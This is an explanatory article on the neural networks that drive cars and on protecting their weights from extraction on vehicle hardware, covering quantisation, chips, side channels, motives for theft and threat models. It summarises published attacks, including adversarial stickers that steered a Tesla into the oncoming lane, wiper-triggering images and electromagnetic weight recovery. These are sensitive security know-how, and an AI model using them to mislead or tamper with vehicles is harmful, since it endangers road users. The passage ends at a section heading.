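# Neural Networks in Cars and the Protection of Models on Vehicle Hardware

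## Neural networks in cars and the computers that run them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers learned from examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Cars on sale in 2026 use them to find other road users in camera images, steer and brake, check that the driver is watching the road, and answer spoken requests. The networks that do the driving run on a computer inside the car.

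This creates a security problem. A manufacturer trains a network once and then ships a copy in every vehicle, so the copies end up with people the manufacturer does not control: owners, rival firms that buy a car to take it apart, researchers with a soldering iron. Model extraction means recovering a network's structure, its learned numbers or its behaviour without permission from the firm that owns it. Protecting a model on vehicle hardware means making that recovery impossible, or at least more expensive than it is worth. (Some developers publish their driving models openly and have no such secret to keep.)

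### What the networks do

Neural networks in cars are most widely used for perception, which turns raw sensor data into a description of the road. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance chips and software, sells a basic version that sits behind the windscreen and faces forward. It warns of collisions, pedestrians and lane departures, and reads speed limits. According to Mobileye's annual report for 2025, over 230 million vehicles have its driver-assistance products.

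Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the usual processing steps. Cameras supply images, radar supplies distances and speeds, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, supplies clouds of points. Software then filters these data, aligns them in time and space and, in many cars, merges them. Next, a mixture of neural networks and hand-written rules detects objects, classifies them, tracks them and predicts what they will do. The choice of sensors varies widely between firms. Tesla's cars use only cameras to drive, while Waymo, Google's robotaxi sister company, adds lidar. stol.it's *Musk konzentriert sich auf Roboter und autonomes Fahren* (2026) reports that many experts do not trust cameras on their own. One Mobileye system feeds data from up to six cameras and five radars into a single chip.

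Once the car has a list of objects, a planner chooses a path between them. The planner need not be a neural network. Mobileye, for example, constrains its driving decisions with a formal safety model that people wrote and can check.

Other developers have merged most of these steps into one large network that takes in camera images and puts out driving commands, an approach known as end-to-end driving. The Chinese carmaker XPeng does this with a vision-language-action model, or VLA. KrASIA's *Is Xpeng's G7 the new benchmark for assisted driving thanks to Turing silicon?* explains that a vision-language model interprets pictures together with text, and that a VLA also produces the outputs that control the car. XPeng unveiled the second version, VLA 2.0, in March 2026, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Because a single set of learned numbers holds most of the driving behaviour in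 an end-to-end system, a thief who copies it gets more than the one component they would get by copying a network from a system of many small networks and hand-written rules.

These systems are no longer rare. Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software at the end of September 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, according to the Tencent News article *特斯拉加速切割"旧故事"，马斯克回应"FSD入华"* (苏, 2026). FSD still requires an attentive driver. Tesla also runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, and on 3 September it put the Cybercab, a model built for that purpose, into service in Austin.

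Driver monitoring uses a cabin camera to judge whether the driver is alert and looking ahead. It needs little enough computation to share a modest chip with the forward camera, and Mobileye offers it on its entry-level chip, along with monitoring of the other occupants (*The fast lane to higher levels of autonomy with the EyeQ™6 SoC*, 2025). Voice assistants have grown quickly. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists phone calls, music and climate control among the new functions of Grok, its in-car assistant, and the National Law Review (2026) reports that carmakers more generally are building frontier AI models into such assistants.

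### Layers, weights and activations

All of these networks consist of layers. A layer takes a list of numbers and produces another list. For each number that it puts out, it multiplies every input by a learned number called a weight, adds up the products and adds one further learned number, the bias. It then passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Written compactly, with x for the inputs, W for the table of weights, b for the biases and f for the non-linear function, the layer computes

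y = f(Wx + b).

Take a layer with three inputs, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. Its first output has the weights 1.5, −2.0 and 0.4 and the bias −0.3:

(1.5 × 0.8) + (−2.0 × 0.2) + (0.4 × 0.5) − 0.3 = 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.7

ReLU leaves this at 0.7. If the second output has the weights −1.0, 0.5 and 1.0 and the bias 0.1, its sum is −0.8 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.1, which ReLU turns into 0. The layer therefore passes (0.7, 0) to the next one.

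Those two numbers are activations, the intermediate values that layers pass on. Activations change with every camera image, while the weights stay the same until the manufacturer sends an update. The architecture is the number, type and size of the layers and how they connect. Without the non-linear function, extra layers would not let the network compute anything new, because two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to one weighted sum with different weights.

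Real layers work the same way at a larger scale. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Camera networks often use fewer weights by applying one small set at every position in the image, an operation called convolution. The totals are still large. KrASIA's *Xpeng's Turing AI chip nears mass production, takes aim at Nvidia* reports that a vision-language model from the carmaker Li Auto has about 2.2 billion parameters (weights and biases together), and cites XPeng's claim that its own chip can handle models with up to 30 billion.

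### From training to the vehicle

Training takes place in a data centre. The machines run the network on recorded driving, measure how far its output is from the desired one, change each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many times. XPeng's training set had reached 110 million video clips by August 2026 (CleanTechnica, 2026). During training, the weights are readable in the memory of the training machines, in the files that save progress, and in every copy an employee makes of those files. Protections in the car do not help if someone steals the weights from any of these places.

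The trained network is often too big for the vehicle, so engineers compress it. They can remove weights that contribute little (pruning), or train a smaller network to imitate the outputs of the large one (distillation). Tesla's update for the second quarter of 2026 describes "v14 lite", a build for older cars that distils the driving behaviour of the newer AI4 computer's software into a version that can run with the cameras and processors of the previous generation, AI3. After compression, the developer holds readable weights for both the original network and the smaller one, but only the smaller one is installed in vehicles. It can still be worth stealing, since it reproduces much of what the large one does.

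The next step is quantisation, which stores and computes the numbers with fewer bits. Training commonly uses floating-point numbers of 16 or 32 bits, and quantisation often converts them to INT8, an 8-bit integer format with 256 possible values. In the example above, the largest weight has a magnitude of 2.0. If the integers run from −127 to 127, each step is worth 2.0/127, or about 0.0157, and the weights 1.5, −2.0 and 0.4 become 95, −127 and 25. Multiplying these integers by the step size gives 1.496, −2.0 and 0.394, and the output changes from 0.7 to 0.694, which is a harmless difference. With 4-bit integers from −7 to 7, the same weights become 5, −7 and 1, and the output drops to 0.586, a 16% error.

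Developers can reduce the damage from rounding with quantisation-aware training, which applies the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. NVIDIA lists this method together with 4-bit computation in a presentation for developers on its Thor platform. Thor's 4-bit format is floating point, so it spaces its 16 values differently from the integers here. Quantisation produces another readable copy of the weights, smaller than the previous one and close to what the car will use.

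A compiler then translates the network for one particular chip. It combines neighbouring layers, decides in which order to compute them, cuts large tables of weights into blocks that fit the chip's internal memory, and selects a routine for each piece of arithmetic. NVIDIA's compiler is called TensorRT. The resulting file looks very different from the developer's original and takes effort to interpret for someone who does not know the format, but it still contains all the weights in a rearranged form. Compilation is also why a fleet contains several versions of what customers regard as one product. XPeng scheduled VLA 2.0 for its cars with two or three of its own chips in September 2026, a "Lite" version for cars with one, and an update for older cars with two NVIDIA Orin chips later in the year. A close relative of the newest model may therefore run on the oldest and least protected computer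 in the fleet.

Before releasing the file, the manufacturer signs it by computing a short fingerprint of the contents and encoding the fingerprint with a private key. The car checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves who issued the file and that nobody has altered it since, but signing does not make the file harder to read. Secure boot uses the same mechanism in a start-up sequence where the computer checks each program's signature before running it. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues traced this sequence in Tesla's HW4 computer, now called AI4. It starts with a fixed program inside the chip, and each program loaded checks the next.

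The file now reaches the car through an over-the-air update. An encrypted connection protects it only in transit, so unless the manufacturer has also encrypted the weights themselves, they are readable on the update server and in the car's flash storage. Tesla encrypts them, and Kühnapfel and colleagues found that the car decrypts them only in protected memory belonging to the accelerator.

When the car starts, software copies the weights from flash into DRAM, the working memory chips beside the processor. During inference, when the trained network runs on new data, the weights move block by block into the accelerator, which multiplies them with the inputs. Without special precautions, the weights stay readable in DRAM the whole time the car is on. Encryption can protect them until they reach the arithmetic circuits, but in any ordinary design, including Tesla's, they must be readable there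 because the multiplier works on the actual numbers.

### Why inference runs on board

A neural network that drives a car has to run in the car, because the delay in reaching a data centre is too long. Otherwise, a manufacturer could avoid most of this exposure by keeping the network in a data centre and sending only commands to the car. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 2.8 metres in 100 milliseconds, and a slow mobile connection can take that long before the server begins to compute. Connections also fail in tunnels, in underground car parks and wherever too many phones share one mast. At the same speed, a car travels about 56 metres during two seconds without an answer.

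The volume of data is a further obstacle. NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits* page lists a capacity of 90 gigabits per second for the camera ports of its Orin vehicle computer. No mobile connection could carry that much data from one car, let alone from all the cars on a motorway. Developers could compress the video before sending it, but this would lose detail and add further delay.

A half-second delay in a voice assistant's response harms nobody, so its network can run in a data centre, in which case the car never holds its weights. Some manufacturers still run cockpit networks on board. KrASIA reports that XPeng's G7 uses two of the company's Turing chips for driving and a third to run a vision-language model for the cockpit. An inventory of what needs protection therefore has to start with which networks the car stores.

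### Current vehicle computers

The main part of a vehicle computer is usually a system on a chip (SoC), a single chip that combines general-purpose processors, controllers and one or more accelerators. An accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. It may be a graphics processor (GPU), which also does other parallel work, or a neural processing unit (NPU), which is used almost entirely for neural networks. Makers state an accelerator's speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), counting one multiplication and one addition as two operations.

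The figures for Tesla's AI4 come from outside the company. Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026) gives the memory size and an approximate bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and chip. Kühnapfel and colleagues describe the accelerator. The figures for XPeng are the company's own claims, reported by the trade site EVMagz. NVIDIA publishes the figures for its own hardware.

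| Computer | Accelerator | Memory | Stated peak speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla AI4 (HW4) | Two SoCs, each with a triple-core NPU | 16 GB per SoC, 32 GB in total; about 384 GB/s | More than 216 TOPS per SoC | Electrek; Kühnapfel and colleagues |
| NVIDIA DRIVE AGX Thor | One SoC with a Blackwell GPU | 64 GB; up to 273 GB/s | 1,000 TOPS (INT8), 2,000 (4-bit) | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA DRIVE AGX Orin | One SoC with an Ampere GPU and a separate deep-learning accelerator | 32 GB; up to 200 GB/s | 254 TOPS (INT8), 87 of them from the separate accelerator | NVIDIA |
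| XPeng Ultra SE / Ultra | Two or three Turing chips, each with two neural cores | Room for models of up to 30 billion parameters, XPeng claims | 1,500 / 2,250 TOPS | EVMagz; KrASIA |

The figures in the second-to-last column are a poor basis for ranking the chips because they depend on numerical precision and on which operations the maker counts. A chip that supports 4-bit numbers can do roughly twice as many operations per second with them as with 8-bit ones. For Jetson Thor, a related product for robots, NVIDIA lists 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations per second with "sparse" weights and 1,035 trillion with dense ones. The sparse figure includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips, so a network without a suitable pattern of zeros runs at half the speed. The sparse INT8 figure for that module is also 1,035 trillion. NVIDIA's automotive page does not label its figures of 1,000 and 2,000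 trillion as sparse or dense, but they are probably sparse because they closely match the sparse figures for Jetson Thor.

Tesla's figure of "more than 216" TOPS for the newer chip is also somewhat doubtful. The previous chip reportedly delivers 72 TOPS with two cores at 2.0 GHz. Three such cores at 2.2 GHz would reach about 119 TOPS, so the higher figure implies either much larger cores or a different way of counting operations.

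Mobileye has an interest in playing down TOPS because its chips have relatively modest figures by its own description, but its evidence is still useful. According to its annual report, the EyeQ6 High processes ten times as many frames per second as the EyeQ5 High with only double the TOPS and 25% more power. The company credits specialised accelerators, each built for a particular type of task. The six-camera system mentioned above needs only one EyeQ6 High, and the planned system for driving without watching the road will use three.

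For large networks, memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic. A model with 30 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 30 GB. On a computer with Thor's bandwidth of 273 GB/s, reading all the weights once takes about 110 milliseconds, however fast the GPU is, and a language model has to do this for each word or piece of a word it generates. At 4 bits per weight, the time halves. Li Auto's model, with 2.2 billion parameters, would need about 8 milliseconds at 8 bits. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called bandwidth "the choke point" when he explained in April 2026 why AI3, with one-eighth of AI4's bandwidth, will never drive unsupervised. This memory traffic also matters for security, because networks this large do not fit inside the chip and their weights must cross the connection between DRAM and accelerator repeatedly while the car drives.

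Cars also keep their computers for a long time. Musk said on 22 November 2026 that Tesla's cars will stay on AI4 and that the faster AI5 will go to the company's robots, according to Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving* (2026). A revision of AI4 with twice the memory is due in 2027. Anyone protecting a model in such a car has to assume that attackers will have years to study hardware that software updates cannot change.

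### Jetson boards and automotive chips

Much of the published research on extracting networks from this kind of hardware used NVIDIA's Jetson boards rather than a Tesla computer or an NVIDIA DRIVE system. Jetson boards are small computers for robots and other devices that run networks on the device itself. Researchers use them largely because anyone can order one. One developer kit costs $3,499 (CNX Software, *$3499 NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit features 2070 TOPS Jetson T5000 SoM for robotics and edge AI*, 2025).

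The two families are closely related. Jetson Thor and DRIVE AGX Thor both have a Blackwell-generation GPU, and both run networks through NVIDIA's programming system CUDA and the compiler TensorRT. The same network, compiled for each, will probably run similar routines in a similar order. Much of the hardware and software around the GPU differs. The Jetson kit has 128 GB of memory, and the DRIVE kit has 64 GB. The automotive version uses silicon qualified for vehicles, runs a separate operating system, DriveOS, and connects to car cameras and to CAN, the network that links a vehicle's control units.

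An attack that works on a Jetson is a good reason to test the related automotive chip, but it doesn't prove that the automotive chip leaks. Patterns that arise from the GPU design and the compiler are likely to carry over. The strength of an electrical signal may not, because it depends on the circuit board, the power supply and whatever else the chip is doing. Access can be the largest difference. On a development board, the researcher is the administrator and can install any program and read the built-in performance counters, whereas a production car with secure boot is meant to block all of that.

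### Side channels

An attacker who cannot read the weights from storage or memory may still learn about them through a side channel, an unintended signal that depends on what a device computes. Examples include how long a step takes, which memory addresses the device accesses and how often, how much power the chip draws, and what electromagnetic radiation it emits. A trace is one recording of such a signal during a computation. Gupta and Passerone list side-channel attacks and model extraction as separate threats to a car's vision system. In practice the two overlap, because an attacker can use a side channel to extract a model.

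The signal may reveal the architecture, because larger layers take longer and move more data, and a convolution produces a different pattern from a fully connected layer. It may reveal the weights, because the power a circuit draws varies slightly with the numbers it multiplies, and each weight is used in the same way for every image. It may also reveal activations, which depend on the current input. An attacker with no interest in copying the model could still use them to learn something about what the camera saw or the network's output.

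## Why manufacturers protect deployed models

Extracting a network from a car takes skill, equipment and time, so an attacker needs a motive. A rival could save the cost of training its own network. An owner might want a feature without paying for it, and a saboteur could use the weights to work out which stickers on the road would mislead the car. Manufacturers want to stop all three, but keeping the weights secret works much better against the rival than against the others.

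### What a model costs to train

Developers pay for recorded driving, for labels that give the training program the right answer for each recording, for computing time and for engineers. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, name these costs as a reason why firms often treat trained models as trade secrets. (Their paper describes an attack that recovers weights from the electromagnetic signals of NVIDIA's Jetson boards.)

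Labelling by hand is slow, and carmakers avoid it where they can. Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page describes algorithms that produce correct labels by combining a vehicle's sensor data across space and time. According to Electrek's *Xpeng spends $500M/year on AI training to beat Tesla FSD* (2026), XPeng's VLA 2.0 learns by imitating human drivers, so recordings of their driving already provide much of the labelling. This shifts spending from human labellers to computers.

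In a conference talk on the same attack, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) said that Tesla's Autopilot consists of 48 networks, which take 70,000 GPU hours to train, at a cost of about $3.5 million. A GPU hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. The first two numbers match Tesla's page, which gives no cost. The slides cite no source for the dollar amount, which works out at $50 per GPU hour. Cloud companies rented out data-centre GPUs for a few dollars an hour in 2024. At $4 an hour, the same training would cost $280,000.

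The 70,000-hour figure is also old. InsideEVs' *What's Behind Tesla's Neural Network For Autopilot And Self-Driving?* quoted it when Tesla had collected about 3 billion miles of Autopilot data. In June 2021, Tesla's training cluster had 5,760 NVIDIA A100 GPUs, as Butcher (2021) reported in *Tesla outlines the capabilities of its AD development supercomputer*. Divided perfectly among them, 70,000 GPU hours of work would have taken about 12 hours. By early 2026, Tesla listed computing power equivalent to more than 230,000 of NVIDIA's newer H100 GPUs at its two Texas clusters, according to Converge Digest, which would cut the time to less than 20 minutes. Tesla would not need clusters of that size for so short a job, so the old figure doesn't show how much computing its training takes today.

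The best figure for 2026 comes from XPeng. Xianming Liu, its head of autonomous driving, confirmed to Electrek in June that he spends roughly 300 million yuan (about $41 million) a month on training, or close to $500 million a year. This is his own rough number, from an interview that also promoted the product. It is a budget rather than the price of one model, and presumably includes experiments and versions that never reached a car. XPeng says that each version of VLA 2.0 consumes over four trillion tokens, the small units into which a model divides its data. It also says that it raised the utilisation of its GPUs from 40% to 90% within a year, which would more than double the useful work each one does.

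Tesla publishes only spending totals that also cover cars, robots and factories. It spent $2.76 billion on research and development in the third quarter of 2026 and expected to invest about $20 billion in the full year, down from an earlier forecast of over $25 billion, according to 刘 (2026), in *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展*. Electricity use allows a rough lower estimate of training costs. Tesla gave the capacity of its Texas training clusters as more than 205 megawatts in mid-2026. Running 205 megawatts around the clock for a year, at an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, would cost about $108 million in electricity alone, though part of that computing serves Tesla's humanoid robot.

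Developing a leading driving system probably costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year in training alone. Repeating the final training run would cost far less for someone who already had the data and the method. A thief who copies the weights avoids both expenses.

### Rivals and paying customers

Liu told Electrek that XPeng and Tesla take much the same approach, scaling up the model and the data, and differ mainly in their data. He argued that Chinese roads supply more unusual situations to learn from. XPeng also publishes papers on parts of its method. If Liu is right, a rival would gain little from learning the architecture. The weights would be more useful, because they contain what the network learned from recordings the rival does not have.

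Leads in this market are short-lived. According to Liu, Musk acknowledged in October 2026 that Tesla had not really established a lead in China, where he said local carmakers compete fiercely. Liu claims that XPeng went from matching version 12 of Tesla's FSD to almost matching version 14 in a few months. At that pace, a copied model that takes a year to extract and adapt is worth much less by the time it works.

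A rival could not simply install a stolen network in its own cars, because the network works with particular cameras in particular positions and its compiled file runs on one kind of chip. It would be more practical for the rival to run the stolen network on its own recordings and distil it into a new one. Even an approximate copy might be enough for this.

A manufacturer that sells its model to other carmakers has more to lose. Volkswagen has licensed VLA 2.0 from XPeng and plans to put it in cars in 2027. Liu suggests that adding another car model to the more than 20 that XPeng already supplies with updates is not very difficult. If so, each further licence brings in money at little extra cost. The weights will then be in cars that a customer designs, builds and services. The contract terms are not public, but a supplier in this position would want them to forbid the customer from copying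 or analysing the network, and would want the hardware to enforce the ban. A carmaker that receives a supplier's software in confidence also has to protect it on the carmaker's own computer.

### Paid features and regional locks

Tesla sells FSD by subscription, so it has a direct financial interest in who can switch it on. 刘 reports that more than 75% of the new cars Tesla delivered in North America in the third quarter of 2026 had FSD, up almost 20 percentage points from the previous quarter. Tesla named growing subscriptions as one reason for its better margin on cars, according to the same source.

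People have already bypassed Tesla's regional restrictions on Full Self-Driving (FSD) on a large scale, without tampering with the model. Carscoops describes devices for about €500 that plug into the car's CAN network and make the car act as if it were in a country where FSD may operate. Teslarati repeats a claim that over 100,000 owners in China installed such modifications. Tesla remotely disabled FSD in cars where it detected the devices, including some whose owners had paid for the feature. Electrek reports that Tesla also emailed owners to warn them that they were "100% liable" for any accident while using one.

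The devices bypass a regional lock, but researchers have bypassed payment checks too. CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the summary of a talk at a German hacker congress, mentions that the speakers had earlier broken into Tesla's infotainment computer and temporarily activated paid features. Encrypting the weights would not have prevented any of this, because the car itself decrypts and runs the network once its software registers the feature as enabled. Keeping the weights secret only hinders someone who wants to run the network on other hardware. To protect income from paid features, a manufacturer has to secure the messages and records that determine whether a feature is available.

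### How access helps an attacker mislead the car

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a network gets it wrong, often by changes that a person would barely notice. Anyone who holds the weights can calculate such changes directly. The calculation produces a gradient, a list that shows for each pixel how much the network's output would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. To lower an output s for an image x, the attacker shifts every pixel by a small amount ε against its gradient:

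x′ = x − ε · sign(∇s(x))

The layer from the worked example in the previous section shows why this is effective. Its inputs were 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, its weights 1.5, −2.0 and 0.4, and its output 0.7. An attacker who knows the weights can reduce the output to 0.31 by lowering the first and third inputs by 0.1 and raising the second, which has a negative weight, by 0.1. Without knowing the weights, an attacker might lower all three inputs by 0.1, but the effects would nearly cancel and the output would be 0.71. In an image with a million pixels, a great many tiny changes can push the output in the same direction.

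Without the weights, the attacker has to find the directions by trial and error. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) shows what this involves on a real car. The researchers studied a Model S 75 running early 2018 software on version 2.5 of Tesla's Autopilot computer, which used NVIDIA chips. They had earlier found a way to gain root access (full administrator rights) to the computer remotely. Tesla had not encrypted the firmware, so the researchers could disassemble the programs and watch them run.

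The researchers found one large network that handled most tasks, including lane detection, and a separate one that estimated the probability of rain from fisheye camera images of the windscreen. They still did not get usable weights, because Tesla had converted the arithmetic to 8-bit integers and compiled some layers into its own GPU code. They therefore treated the networks as black boxes, replacing the image just before it entered and reading the result just after it came out. Each attempt took at least a second, so estimating a single gradient by changing one pixel at a time would take at least 14 days for the lane camera's 1,280 by 960 pixel images.

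For the wipers, the researchers chose a search that needed less computation. It started with 50 random patterns of faint noise, tested each on the car's computer, and moved all of them towards the patterns that had scored best. This raised the rain score of one dry image from 0.0113 to 0.8204 and started the wipers, although the picture looked almost the same to a person. The noise could not be reproduced outside the computer, because nobody can adjust every pixel that a camera sees. The researchers therefore put a television in front of the car and let the search adjust the picture on the screen, using the car's own rain score as feedback. The search produced a texture resembling stone or water, which turned the wipers on.

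Lane detection was harder to disrupt. Patches around a lane line made the left lane vanish from the car's display, but they were so conspicuous that the researchers judged the function robust. They then tried to make the car detect a lane that did not exist. Three small squares were enough in a digital image, so they put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection. With Autosteer on, the car treated the stickers as the continuation of its right-hand lane line and drove into the oncoming lane. The paper gives no success rate over repeated drives.

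Root access was necessary for developing these attacks but not for using them. The stickers and the television would work on another car with the same software whose computer nobody had opened. (A third demonstration, in which the researchers steered the car with a gamepad, did need control of the computer and had nothing to do with the network's mistakes.)

Tesla's replies appear on the Tencent Keen Security Lab website. The company said that the television test was unrealistic and not a safety issue, and that drivers can operate the wipers by hand. It responded to the sticker test by saying that drivers can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so. Tesla had fixed the main vulnerability behind the gamepad demonstration with updates in 2017 and 2018, before it received the report. Musk was friendlier, writing "Solid work by Keen, as usual", the South China Morning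 Post reported. According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla praised the effort but ruled out a bug bounty payment.

Tesla's reply that a driver could take over was reasonable for its 2019 product, but it doesn't apply to the Cybercab, which has no driver. The study is still weak evidence for keeping the weights secret, because the researchers misled the car without using them. They needed a computer that would accept their images and show them the scores. Blocking that kind of access would have hindered them more than encrypting the weights.

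Attackers can also design a misleading object using a network other than the one they are targeting. Gupta and Passerone describe road posters that caused several camera-based detectors to report objects that were not there, and an object that misled seven 3D detection models even though its designers saw only each model's final output. Hiding the weights slows down an attacker who wants a precise result on one model, but it does not remove the weakness, and a manufacturer that relies on secrecy may leave it unfixed for someone else to find.

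### Trade secrets and employees

Trade-secret law gives manufacturers a further reason to protect the weights technically. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of the same year has a similar test. Neither law requires perfect security. Typical measures are confidentiality agreements, limits on which employees can open a file, records of who opened it, and encryption in the product.

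Encryption matters here because both laws generally allow reverse engineering. The American act excludes it from its definition of improper means. The European directive lets people study, take apart and test a product that they lawfully possess, unless a valid obligation such as a contract prevents them. If a rival buys a car and reads unprotected weights from its flash storage, the manufacturer may therefore have no trade-secret claim. The readable parts of Tesla's 2018 firmware would have been poorly protected by this standard. Other rules, such as licence terms and laws against bypassing technical locks, may still apply, and they differ between countries. Copyright protection is uncertain because a training program, rather than a person, chose the weights.

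Employees can also copy the files at work. In March 2019, Tesla sued the engineer Guangzhi Cao in a federal court in California, accusing him of taking Autopilot source code before he left for XPeng. XPeng was not a defendant in the case, Tesla v. Cao. Cao admitted that he had uploaded source code to his personal cloud storage but denied wrongdoing. The two sides settled in 2021, and Cao paid Tesla as part of the settlement.

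In Valeo v. NVIDIA, from 2023, the French car-parts supplier Valeo sued NVIDIA over source code. The two firms were working on parking assistance for the same carmaker. According to Valeo's complaint, an engineer who had moved from Valeo to NVIDIA accidentally revealed Valeo's code while sharing his screen in a video call between the firms, and his former colleagues recognised it. A German court convicted the engineer in 2023. NVIDIA told Valeo that it had no interest in the code.

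Both disputes concerned source code, but an employee can copy a file of weights just as easily, and the weights are often more useful without further work. Readable copies exist at several stages between training and the update server, so a manufacturer that spends heavily on protecting the car's hardware but little on controlling internal access leaves the easier route to the model open.

### Open models and outside access

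Some firms give driving models away. The American company comma.ai publishes openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to many existing cars. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software, and the trained networks come with the code. The company earns money from the device that runs openpilot.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo is a family of models for driving research. NVIDIA released the first, Alpamayo 1, in January 2026 with about 10 billion parameters. It licensed the weights for non-commercial use and the code that runs them under the more permissive Apache licence, and announced that later models would have options for commercial use. NVIDIA presents the models as teachers from which carmakers can distil smaller networks for their vehicles. A carmaker can therefore start from public weights and still end up with a private network that it wants to protect. NVIDIA benefits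 in either case because it sells the computers used for training and those used in the car.

XPeng may be moving in the same direction. Parameter reports that the company announced it would open-source VLA 2.0. XPeng also licenses VLA 2.0 to Volkswagen, so this would be odd unless the release leaves out the trained weights or the version in the cars. The report is weak evidence, however, because it credits the model with 720 billion parameters, 24 times what XPeng claims its chip can handle.

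These examples show that secrecy is a business decision, but not that Tesla would be wise to abandon it, since a company that sells devices or chips loses little when others copy its network. Openness clearly benefits safety research. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack in which patterns that look like dirt on the road make a lane-centring system steer to the left. The researchers who developed it worked on openpilot, where they could calculate gradients from the published model instead of spending months breaking into a car. A malicious attacker has the same advantage, but comma.ai and everyone else can read the results and work on a fix.

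Crash investigators have a stronger claim to access, but they usually need records of what the cameras saw, what the software detected and which commands it gave, rather than the model's weights. The speakers at the CCC congress argued that the hardware security that keeps Tesla's models from competitors also keeps outsiders from these records. The speakers obtained such records, along with cryptographic keys, by disturbing the computer's supply voltage. In Benavides v. Tesla, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, an expert for the plaintiffs recovered data from the car's Autopilot computer that Tesla had said it did not have. In August 2025, a jury awarded about $243 million in damages against Tesla.

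A manufacturer can grant this kind of access without giving up its model by encrypting recordings and weights under different keys and giving an investigator only the key to the recordings. Some questions, such as whether the car would have braked if the pedestrian had worn a lighter coat, can only be answered by running the network on altered images. A locked vehicle computer could do that and return only the outputs, but the researchers in China used this kind of access to find their adversarial images. The manufacturer could keep the test computer on its own premises and record every query. The investigator would then depend on the firm under investigation to load the right software, but could check this by comparing the file's fingerprint with the one from the crashed car.

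## Deciding which attacks to defend against

A manufacturer cannot stop every attack on a computer it has sold, so it has to choose which ones to make harder. Car engineers usually do this with the method in ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity. They estimate how hard each attack is and how much damage it would do, then decide how much to spend on preventing it. The method needs some adjustment for a neural network, because someone can steal one without harming anybody on the road.

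### The attackers

The table describes typical cases.

| Attacker | Access | Time | Equipment | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | One car, without administrator rights | Years, in spare hours | Plug-in devices and online instructions | Features without paying, or outside the permitted region |
| Rival manufacturer | Several cars and spare computers, which it can afford to destroy | Months to years | A professional hardware laboratory | A copy of the model, or knowledge of how it works |
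| Repair or tuning business | Many customers' cars | Hours or days per car | Diagnostic tools and chip programmers | Repairs, or modifications to sell |
| Researcher | One or a few computers, often second-hand | Months | A university or private laboratory | A publication, or evidence about a crash |
| Malicious app | Software on the car's computer, with limited rights | As long as it stays installed | Only what the car offers, such as timers | Personal data, or a way into other systems |
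| Remote intruder | The mobile connection, a phone app or the manufacturer's servers | Until someone notices | Ordinary computers | Models, data or control of many cars at once |

Several of these routes also appear in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the main international rule on car cybersecurity, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its list of threats includes third-party apps, dongles in the diagnostic port, debugging connections left over from development, and staff who abuse their access to servers.

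Attackers also build on each other's work. Pickford, Attale and colleagues, in *Systematic Risk Characterisation of Hardware Threats to Automotive Systems*, describe an attack that used a device to copy the key of a Tesla Model X. Building the device took expertise and detailed knowledge of the key's electronics, but someone with much less skill could then use it on any key that Tesla had not yet updated. Similarly, a tuning shop can turn a researcher's published attack on a vehicle computer into a product, or a rival can use it to save a year of work.

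An app can time its own work to detect when another program slows it down, though it cannot measure a chip's radiation. These delays may reveal something about the driving network, depending largely on whether the app and the network share a chip. A remote intruder who gains administrator rights, as the Tencent researchers did on a Tesla, can copy whatever the car's ordinary software can read.

### Owning the target

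The operator of a cloud server sees every request, can block a suspicious customer, and keeps the chips behind a locked door. A person who buys a car can disconnect its antenna, take out the computer, and work on it for a year without the manufacturer noticing. If an attack ruins the board, they can buy another from a scrapyard.

Physical access to the hardware matters most for side-channel attacks. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, compared published attacks that recover networks from timing, power use or electromagnetic signals. The general assumptions behind these attacks are that the attacker can get close to the device, record its signals and practise on an identical one, and that the device has no countermeasures. A customer of a cloud service would struggle to meet any of the first three conditions. Anyone who buys two copies of a vehicle computer meets all three, so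 the manufacturer controls only whether the device has countermeasures.

A successful attack on one car may expose the model used across the whole fleet, because cars of the same version carry the same weights. Giving each car its own encryption key does not prevent this, since the key from one car still decrypts that car's copy and a thief needs only one copy. Separate keys still help in other ways, for example by stopping the thief from decrypting personal data stored in other people's cars.

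Extracting a key does more harm when a manufacturer uses the same key across a product line, because an attacker can then use it against devices they have never opened. Pickford and colleagues mention a 2018 attack on KeeLoq, a cipher for remote car keys, in which researchers recovered a manufacturer's key from power measurements.

### From asset to attack path

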